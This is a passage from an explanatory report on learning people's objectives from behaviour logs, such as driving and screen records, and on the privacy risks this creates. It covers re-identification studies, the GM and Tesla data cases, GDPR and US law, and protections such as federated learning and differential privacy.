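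To test transfer to new people, the researchers also trained a single LongNAP model on ten people and tested it on five others, whose history it could still look up. Its lead over the commercial model shrank from 39% to 13%, and it had no lead for two of the five. This is roughly what one would expect from a starting estimate based on so few people. But LongNAP predicts actions, so even a perfect score would not show that it had identified anyone's goals.

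### Clicks and what people say they want

People often click on things they would not choose on reflection. *Data for IRL* gives the more serious example of an addict who takes a drug despite knowing and caring about the harm. A program with no model of addiction might infer that the person places little value on their health.

Suppose someone's feed offers a celebrity video and a long article, and they click on the video 80% of the time. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, the video scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the article. But when the same person chooses in the morning what to look at that evening, they pick the article 73% of the time, so the article scores about 1 higher. A program could predict both choices accurately, but the clicks alone would not be enough to determine which choice the person would endorse on reflection, because people can regret reading out of duty as well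 as wasting an evening on videos.

Shaikh and colleagues raise this problem for their own system. They point out that an accurate user model could help people indulge in things that are not good for them, such as cancelling meetings with a supervisor to make time for ice cream.

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares goals inferred from screen records with people's own view of what matters to them. Its program, Tempo, groups clicks and keystrokes into actions, actions into activities, and activities into long-term goals. Someone who updates a budget, looks up schools and messages their partner is probably planning to move house. They may want to give a growing family a stable home or to leave a place where they no longer belong, and more screenshots would not necessarily show which. Tempo therefore also prompts people to describe their circumstances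 beforehand and to correct its conclusions afterwards.

Fourteen people ran Tempo on their laptops for a week. The median participant supplied about 1,500 usable screenshots, or around three hours of active use. Participants then rated goals from three versions of the program on scales from −3 to +3, without knowing which version each goal came from.

All three versions were about equally accurate, with 79% or 80% of goals rated +1 or higher. They differed in how well the goals reflected what people cared about:

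- The simplest version inferred goals directly from the screen records. Asked whether its goals as a set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do, participants gave an average of 0.07, almost exactly neutral.
- Grouping the records into actions and activities first raised that average to 0.79.
- Adding people's own descriptions raised the share of individual goals that reflected their priorities from 73% to 87%, although it did not improve the rating of the set as a whole.

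A program can describe someone's behaviour accurately and still miss what they think they are working towards. One participant said the goals the simplest version inferred for him were more like things he just did, such as watching YouTube.

The rise from 73% to 87% probably overstates how much better the program became at inferring goals. The advance questions asked about people's priorities in six areas of life, so the program may partly have repeated their answers back to them. One participant thought it had read too much of what she had written into mundane actions, and another had to correct its inference that he was switching to a career in software. The screen records also contained more work than leisure, which skewed the inferred goals towards work.

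An easier way to get people's own view is to record how they respond to suggestions. The assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) records whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored its recent suggestions, and uses this when interpreting new screenshots. This is better evidence than screenshots alone, but a click to accept a suggestion also has to be interpreted. Someone who accepts a reminder to exercise may dismiss the same reminder an hour later, and the program would still have to decide which response to follow.

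### Learning named values from demonstrations

The computer-use programs describe goals in words, so they don't show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn such trade-offs between named values in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

As in their work on groups of people, they separate what a value means from how much weight someone gives it. The first step learns the meanings from comparisons of how much better one trajectory serves a value than another does, and the second uses IRL to infer an individual's weights from behaviour. In their example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route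 totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower.

The method was tested in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism against proximity. The program recovered their weights almost exactly and predicted over 99% of their preferences between random pairs of trajectories. In the other, travellers on a network based on Shanghai's roads balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program predicted at least 95% of their preferences but got some of the weights wrong. For one traveller, whose weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

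The mistake arose because fast roads on this map also tend to save fuel, so a traveller in a hurry looks like one who cares about the environment. The wrong weights do little harm on the same map but could fail under new conditions. Suppose a new route scores 4 higher than another on sustainability, 1 lower on efficiency and the same on comfort. Under the inferred weights, the new route scores 0.15 × 4 − 0.45 = 0.15 higher overall, but the traveller would reject it because they don't care about fuel.

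Both tests were highly artificial. The researchers chose the values in advance, and the simulated people all agreed on what each value meant and always acted on their values. The first step used computer-generated comparisons with exact scores, 7,000 in one world and 10,000 in the other. In the second step, the researchers calculated directly how often each simulated person would take each action, so the program did not have to learn from a limited log. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested sequences of real decisions, and that their assumption of shared meanings may fail in a multicultural society.

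### From drivers to people in society

Success with drivers is a good reason to expect similar results in activities that resemble traffic, such as cycling or walking through a crowded station. Cameras can record most of the relevant actions, the consequences appear quickly, and a program can simulate the alternatives. Researchers would still need new records and new weights, because a comfortable distance between pedestrians is very different from one between cars.

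The driving research is a much weaker reason to expect a program to infer what people want from their friends or their government. The computer-use studies show that a program can describe some longer-term goals in terms people recognise, but not that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can. Their programs relied on a language model's general knowledge of people, sometimes supplemented by the person's own account, and none of them computed a reward function, which is what IRL does.

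None of these studies inferred a person's objective from one activity and used it to predict the same person's choices in another. Researchers could test this directly by estimating from driving logs how much delay each driver accepts to help a stranger, then checking whether that estimate predicts the driver's willingness to help colleagues more accurately than the average for everyone does. A positive result would be the first good evidence that a driving log contains information about how a person behaves away from the road.

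## What do the records expose, and can objectives be learned without exposing people?

A driving log can reveal where someone lives, when they leave for work and whom they visit. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can learn objectives from much less information. Maximum-entropy IRL uses only the feature averages of the recorded choices, and an average over thousands of drivers need not expose any of them. But someone normally has to collect the full logs to compute those averages, and the logs contain information about many people besides the driver.

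### Drivers, passengers and bystanders

A leaked log could harm drivers the most, though they may at least have agreed to the recording. Allison Haley, a district attorney quoted in the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), says a car's precise location reveals details such as the driver's home, workplace, children's school and place of worship.

Consent to recording usually comes from whoever bought the car or signed up for a service, but other people may drive it. Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016), in *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, imagine a mother who declines to pay for night-time insurance for her newly licensed son. He drives one night anyway. The insurer's device in the car identifies him as the driver, and the insurer cancels her policy.

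Passengers leave little trace in steering data, but a recorded trip to a clinic may have been for a passenger, and a cabin camera or microphone records passengers directly. Information from outside the car can also identify passengers. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how published New York taxi records exposed celebrities' journeys because paparazzi photographs often showed the cabs' identification numbers.

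Bystanders include pedestrians, cyclists, people in their own driveways and everyone in the surrounding cars. Few drivers of the 110,000 vehicles in the highD drone footage can have known about the drone. When a car estimates the social value orientation of a stranger driving in the next lane, that person has no way to see or correct the estimate. Nobody can ask these people for consent in advance, so protecting them requires limits on what companies collect and keep.

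### A few times and places are enough

Removing names from a location log does little to hide the people in it. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied three months of phone records from a million people. The records gave times only to the nearest hour and places only to within about a square kilometre. Four randomly chosen points from a person's record, each a time and a place, were enough to single that person out in 98% of cases, and two points were enough in 69%.

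A dataset has to grow enormously before the people in it become much harder to single out. If each known time and place fitted one person in 100, and these points were unrelated, four such points together would fit one person in 100 million. Among 60 million people, an average of 0.6 others would then match by chance. A fifth point would reduce this to 0.006.

Real movements are less random than that, since neighbours often work in the same places. Farzanehfar and colleagues therefore built a statistical model from the real records, which predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Under weaker assumptions, they also proved that at least 22% would be singled out with four points and at least 87% with five. Another researcher had earlier estimated the figure at about 1% for some 20 million people. Farzanehfar and colleagues used that researcher's method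 to extrapolate from 200,000 people to a million, with two known points. It predicted 30%, but the true figure was about 70%.

The risk depends on how much people's records contain. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen. To put a name to a unique record, an attacker also needs to know a few of the person's movements from another source, such as social media posts, and that the person is in the dataset. A neighbour or an employer could easily learn both.

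### Recognising drivers by their pedals and steering

A log with its coordinates deleted still records how someone drives, and that can also be used for *re-identification*, which means linking a nameless record to a particular person. Enev and colleagues had 15 people drive the same car around a car park and then along a 50-mile route near Seattle. A program trained on 15 minutes of each person's braking on the open road identified the right driver 87% of the time from the brake pedal alone. When trained on 90% of each person's driving, it was always right.

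Enev and colleagues tested their method under unusually favourable conditions, with everyone driving the same route at the same time of day and even listening to the same radio station. In *Driver Identification via the Steering Wheel*, Gahr, Liu and colleagues (2019) recorded 72 Swiss roadside-assistance drivers at work for five months, all in the same model of car. On these recordings, Enev and colleagues' method identified fewer than 15% of drivers correctly in groups of 15. Gahr and colleagues' neural network, which used steering and average speed, did much better.

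For *DriveDNA* (2026), Wang, Li and Zhou collected 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 people in 115 car models. They tested their program on drivers who were not in its training data, giving it five minutes of each person's driving for reference. The table also includes an older field test, which *Extracting vehicle sensor signals from CAN logs for driver re-identification* (2019) summarises.

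| Study | Drivers to choose from | Evidence | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enev and colleagues | 15 | Brake pedal | 87% | 7% |
| Older field test | 276 | Pedals | 77% | 0.4% |
| Gahr and colleagues | 15 | Steering and average speed | 76% | 7% |
| Gahr and colleagues | 72 | Steering and average speed | 36% | 1.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Not stated | Vehicle's movement | 44% | About 1.3% |

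The programs may partly recognise the car or the road instead of the person. Wang and colleagues measured how often their program rated two clips of the same driver as more alike than two clips of different drivers. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. Their program scored 0.935 on the vehicle's movement. To check whether it was recognising the car or the road, they compared only clips from the same model of car in similar driving conditions, and the score fell to 0.811. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the driver.

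A program that used only the forward video scored 0.937 overall but 0.675 on the matched clips, apparently because it was recognising places. Its score rose to 0.962 when Wang and colleagues compared drivers of the same model of car on their usual roads. This is a problem for research on driving style, but drivers are no less exposed if a program recognises them by their street rather than their braking. A program could identify the route 197 times as often as chance even from movement data without coordinates.

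In these studies, the program matches a new drive to a sample from a known driver. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) argues that publishing such data is therefore fairly safe, because an attacker would need a large database of drivers and their habits, and anyone with such a database would have no use for the published data. The paper is right that an attacker would need such a database, but carmakers and data brokers have them. They could also learn something new by linking their databases to a published log, such as how a customer drives in a second car.

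### An inferred objective is information about a person

The weights a learned reward function gives to a driver's progress and closeness to other cars describe that driver's taste for risk. An insurer, an employer or a court might want that description more than the log it came from, because the reward function can be used to predict what the driver would do in new situations, while the log only records what they have done. A company could also delete a thousand hours of driving logs and still keep the eight weights learned from them.

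Those numbers might even identify the driver. Huang and colleagues learned seven weights for each person and set the eighth by hand. If a program could reliably sort each of the seven into three levels, there would be 2,187 possible combinations. If those were equally common, knowing a driver's combination would narrow 10,000 drivers to about five. A minute of driving doesn't determine the weights that well, but months of driving might.

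California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences about a person's preferences and behaviour as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Inferences can also do harm when they are wrong. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* points out that sudden braking may reflect a driver's style or a proper response to danger, and that the car's internal signals don't show which. A driver whose commute passes a school could be wrongly judged reckless for braking suddenly when children step into the road.

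Keeping a reward function secret may not protect it if other people can observe the policy. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, trained programs on 24 small grid worlds, using eight methods that add noise during training to protect the rewards. They then used IRL to try to reconstruct the rewards from the finished policies. More noise did not make the reconstructions less accurate, so it gave little extra protection. The reconstructions may still not have been close to the true rewards, since many rewards fit the same policy. The attack also used exact knowledge of how each grid world worked, which nobody has for traffic.

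### What companies did with the data

General Motors (GM) offered OnStar, a connected-car service that gave directions and could summon an ambulance after a crash. According to the California Attorney General, GM sold the names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, between 2020 and 2024. GM stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell such data. The brokers meant to build a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices, which is close to selling an inferred objective.

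The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, made similar allegations about data from millions of vehicles nationwide. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) notes that GM ended its Smart Driver programme less than two months after the New York Times reported on the sales. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from the sales. In May 2026, California announced a settlement with a $12.75 million penalty, subject to court approval.

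After the sale, a record of hard braking that could have helped an ambulance crew became a reason to charge the driver more for insurance. Californians did not pay higher premiums, probably because state law forbids insurers from using driving data to set prices. According to the Attorney General, drivers in other states did pay more.

The Tesla case is closer to machine learning, because the company had collected the footage to train its driving software. Asia Financial's *Tesla Workers Shared Images Recorded by Customers' Cars* explains that human labellers mark the objects in customers' images so that the software can learn how to respond. Reuters reported in 2023 that groups of employees had shared some of this footage on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One former employee told Reuters, "We could see inside people's garages and their private properties" (Fortune, 2023).

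Many of the people in the footage had never dealt with Tesla. Engadget's *Tesla employees reportedly shared videos captured by cameras on customers' cars* mentions videos of a naked man walking towards a vehicle and of a speeding Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. The Latin Times reports that a former employee thought several recordings came from cars that were parked and switched off.

The evidence consists of anonymous accounts. Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images* says that Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees and that just over a dozen agreed to answer questions. Their accounts can't establish how common the sharing was. No buyer or hacker was involved, so a promise not to sell footage would not have prevented the sharing. As long as people have to label the recordings, some employees will see them. Two US senators, Markey and Blumenthal, asked Tesla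 why its rules and technical safeguards had failed to stop the sharing.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Farzanehfar and colleagues explain that data count as anonymous only if people cannot be identified with the technology available at the time, allowing for later advances. By that standard, a driving log without names is usually still personal data.

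The GDPR requires a company to specify a purpose when it collects personal data, and restricts later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. A carmaker that recorded braking to diagnose worn brakes can't assume it may use the same records to model drivers' attitudes to risk. It also needs a legal basis for training, likely consent or legitimate interest. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and people can withdraw it. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people recorded don't outweigh its own.

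In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI models in some cases. This matters most for bystanders, whose consent a company can't realistically obtain. Because the company must justify its use of the data, it also has a legal reason to blur faces and delete what it doesn't use.

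Since 7 July 2026, a separate EU rule has required every new car and van to have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* explains that manufacturers may choose the technology, provided it gives a warning within 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour or more, so some press reports are wrong to say the rule requires a driver-facing camera. Most systems do use one, however, according to CTIF, the international association of fire and rescue services.

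The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) forbids these systems to identify drivers biometrically. They may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function, within a closed system. Critics cited in IBTimes UK's *Every New EU Car Now Watches Your Every Move* object that the rule sets no time limit for keeping data and requires no independent audit. The restriction is a drawback for IRL, because knowing where drivers look would help a program distinguish a bold driver from one who hasn't seen the next car.

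American regulators have acted mainly against particular companies. The FTC's order against GM, for example, binds no other carmaker. It became final on 14 January 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as emergencies.

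State laws differ. California requires companies to collect only the data they need and to limit later uses. The GM settlement was the Attorney General's first action to enforce the data minimization rule. It gives GM 180 days to delete the driving data it has kept, except for some limited internal uses, unless customers expressly agree otherwise. Michigan's insurance regulator told Michigan Public that the state does not prohibit insurers from using third-party data.

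China's rules on car data, in force since October 2021, cover bystanders. If a company records people outside the car for driving safety, can't get their consent, and sends the data out of the car, it must make the data anonymous. It can do this by deleting images that identify people or by obscuring their faces. The rules also encourage companies to process data inside the car and to leave collection off by default.

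### Blurring faces and trimming trips

Blurring faces protects bystanders from casual recognition, but it also removes information that drivers use. A driver approaching a crossing looks at a pedestrian's face to judge whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. If the face is blurred in the log, the program can't learn that drivers slow down less for pedestrians who have noticed the car, and it may attribute the difference to something else, such as distance from the kerb.

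Blurring faces and number plates does little to protect the driver, who can still be identified from the buildings and road layout. Wang and colleagues blur both, remove coordinates, and require researchers to sign an agreement prohibiting re-identification before they can use the raw video. But their public release includes numerical summaries of the video, and they state that the release is sufficient to reproduce all their results, including recognising drivers from video alone.

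To hide a driver's home, a company can cut off the beginning and end of each trip. If it deletes everything within, say, 500 metres of the starting point, trips from home will all first appear on a circle of that radius, and three trips in different directions are enough to find the home at its centre. Hiding a fixed area whose centre is a random distance from the home is safer. Either way, the log loses parking and driving on residential streets, where children are most likely to step out. It also loses the exact destination, the one goal in the taxi study that researchers could check.

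The middle of the trip still contains enough times and places to single most people out. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite research in which this risk fell only slowly as locations and times were made less precise. Reducing precision is an especially poor option for IRL, because an error of 1.5 metres already matters when measuring the gap between two cars. A company can keep exact gaps and speeds and discard map positions, but it must first extract any location-based features it wants to use, such as speed limits and road signs.

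### Learning inside the car

A car can also fit the reward function on board and send only the result to the manufacturer. This approach, *federated learning*, would keep footage of garages and pedestrians away from employees. *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies it to robots and cars that share learned reward functions instead of recordings.

The paper warns that simply averaging the rewards can give poor or unstable results when some machines have too little data or computing power to fit their own rewards well. In the three-option example, if a driver had never taken the tight gap, fitting that car's reward would push the closeness weight up without limit, and one such car could ruin the average for everyone. *FedRLHF* (2024), which applies the same idea to learning from human feedback, also notes that differences between users can make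 training unstable.

The cars can avoid this by fitting one shared reward together. In each round, every car calculates the gap between its own observed feature averages and those the current model predicts, and the manufacturer adds up the gaps. This takes many rounds of communication, and each car has to simulate its own alternatives. Engineers also can't look at the footage to explain odd results, such as the false collisions caused by tracking errors in NGSIM.

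A car can keep its recordings and still reveal its driver's objective if it sends out a reward fitted to that driver. That reward is exactly the personal information an insurer would want. Sending the gap between the driver's observed averages and the expected averages is hardly better if the manufacturer can calculate the expected ones, because it can then recover the observed ones.

Cars can hide these individual messages by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one car adds 5.3 to its message and another subtracts 5.3, the total is still correct, but neither message is meaningful by itself. However, the total can still expose a driver if the manufacturer computes it once with that driver and once without, because the difference is that driver's contribution.

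### Adding noise to the averages

*Differential privacy* protects the total as well, by adding enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Prakash and colleagues give the standard definition, which here becomes

P(result from log d) ≤ e^ε × P(result from log d′) + δ

The logs d and d′ differ only in one person's data, and the inequality must hold for every possible set of results. The privacy parameter ε limits how much one person's data can affect the probabilities, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The term δ allows a very small chance that the protection fails, and the simplest methods set it to zero. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one person's real trip as with a different trip in its place. An attacker who thought two trips equally likely could then become at most 73% sure of the right one.

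Suppose n people each contribute one trip, described by progress and closeness on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing one person's trip can change each average by at most 1/n, and the two averages together by at most 2/n. A standard method draws noise for each average from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is the largest possible change divided by ε:

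noise scale = (2/n) / ε

When ε is 1, this is 0.0002 for 10,000 people and 0.02 for 100. The next table shows the effect on the progress weight in the three-option example, where the best fit was 3.52. The last two columns give approximate standard deviations.

| People | Noise scale | Uncertainty from the noise | Uncertainty from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

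With 100 people, the noise added for privacy causes more error than the shortage of data, but with 10,000 it hardly matters. The error from this noise shrinks in proportion to the number of people, while ordinary sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Protecting privacy therefore reduces accuracy only a little for a large fleet, but a lot for a small study. It also reduces accuracy a lot for small groups within a large fleet, such as drivers who use wheelchairs, whose objectives a designer may particularly want to get right.

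The calculation assumes one trip per person. A taxi driver who supplied 100 of 10,000 trips could move each average by 0.01, and the noise would have to be 100 times as large to hide their contribution. Averaging each person's trips first, and then averaging across people, avoids this and stops those who drive most from having the most influence.

#### The alternatives need protection too

Noisy averages protect what each driver chose, but not the alternatives, which the program generates from the recorded traffic situation. If those alternatives include turning into a particular private drive, they show where the driver was, even if the log conceals the driver's choice.

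One solution is to generate the alternatives from invented or public traffic situations. The program then compares real drivers' averages with those expected in these other situations, and any difference between the real and substitute situations distorts the weights. If the invented roads are emptier than the real ones, for instance, drivers will seem to like being close to other vehicles more than they do.

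The other solution is to add noise in every round of fitting to the difference between observed and expected averages, which covers choices and alternatives together. But each round releases new information. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that the privacy parameter accumulates over repeated releases. By the simplest accounting, 200 rounds with a total ε of 1 leave 0.005 for each round. One person's difference can also lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which doubles their possible influence. The noise scale in each round becomes

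(4/n) / 0.005 = 800/n

The noise is 0.08 for 10,000 people and 8 for 100, on averages that can't exceed 1. More refined accounting reduces the noise considerably, and errors in separate rounds partly cancel, but researchers would still learn almost nothing from a small study.

#### One person's own objective

An objective for a single driver is the hardest to protect, because the driver's data isn't averaged with anyone else's. With n = 1 and ε = 1, the noise scale is 2, twice the full range of each average. Reducing it to 0.02 would require ε = 100, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 10⁴³ and so gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

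Recording more trips helps to conceal a single trip, but not the person. If a driver has logged 1,000 trips, replacing one changes each average by at most 0.001, so a noise scale of 0.002 is enough to hide a visit to a clinic. Anyone who saw the result could still tell that the driver prefers tight gaps.

*Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes adding noise to the rewards before computing a policy, so that observers of the policy learn less about the rewards. It reports success in simulation and leaves tests on real robots to later work. With this noise, a personalised car would drive a little less the way its owner likes.

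The simplest protection is to keep what is learned about each owner in the car. A manufacturer can learn a general reward from averages over thousands of people, with random noise added, and each car can then adjust that reward to its owner without sending the adjustment anywhere. Anyone who steals the car's data, or obtains it through a court, could still read the adjustment.

In some cases the car may not need information specific to one driver. Wang and colleagues found that five minutes of a driver's own data reduced the error in predicting their next five seconds of movement by only about 0.8%, although it improved estimates of the range of likely movements more consistently. The representation that was best at recognising drivers did not improve the predictions. An estimate of how willing a stranger in the next lane is to make room is useful for a few seconds, and the car can delete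 it once they have passed.
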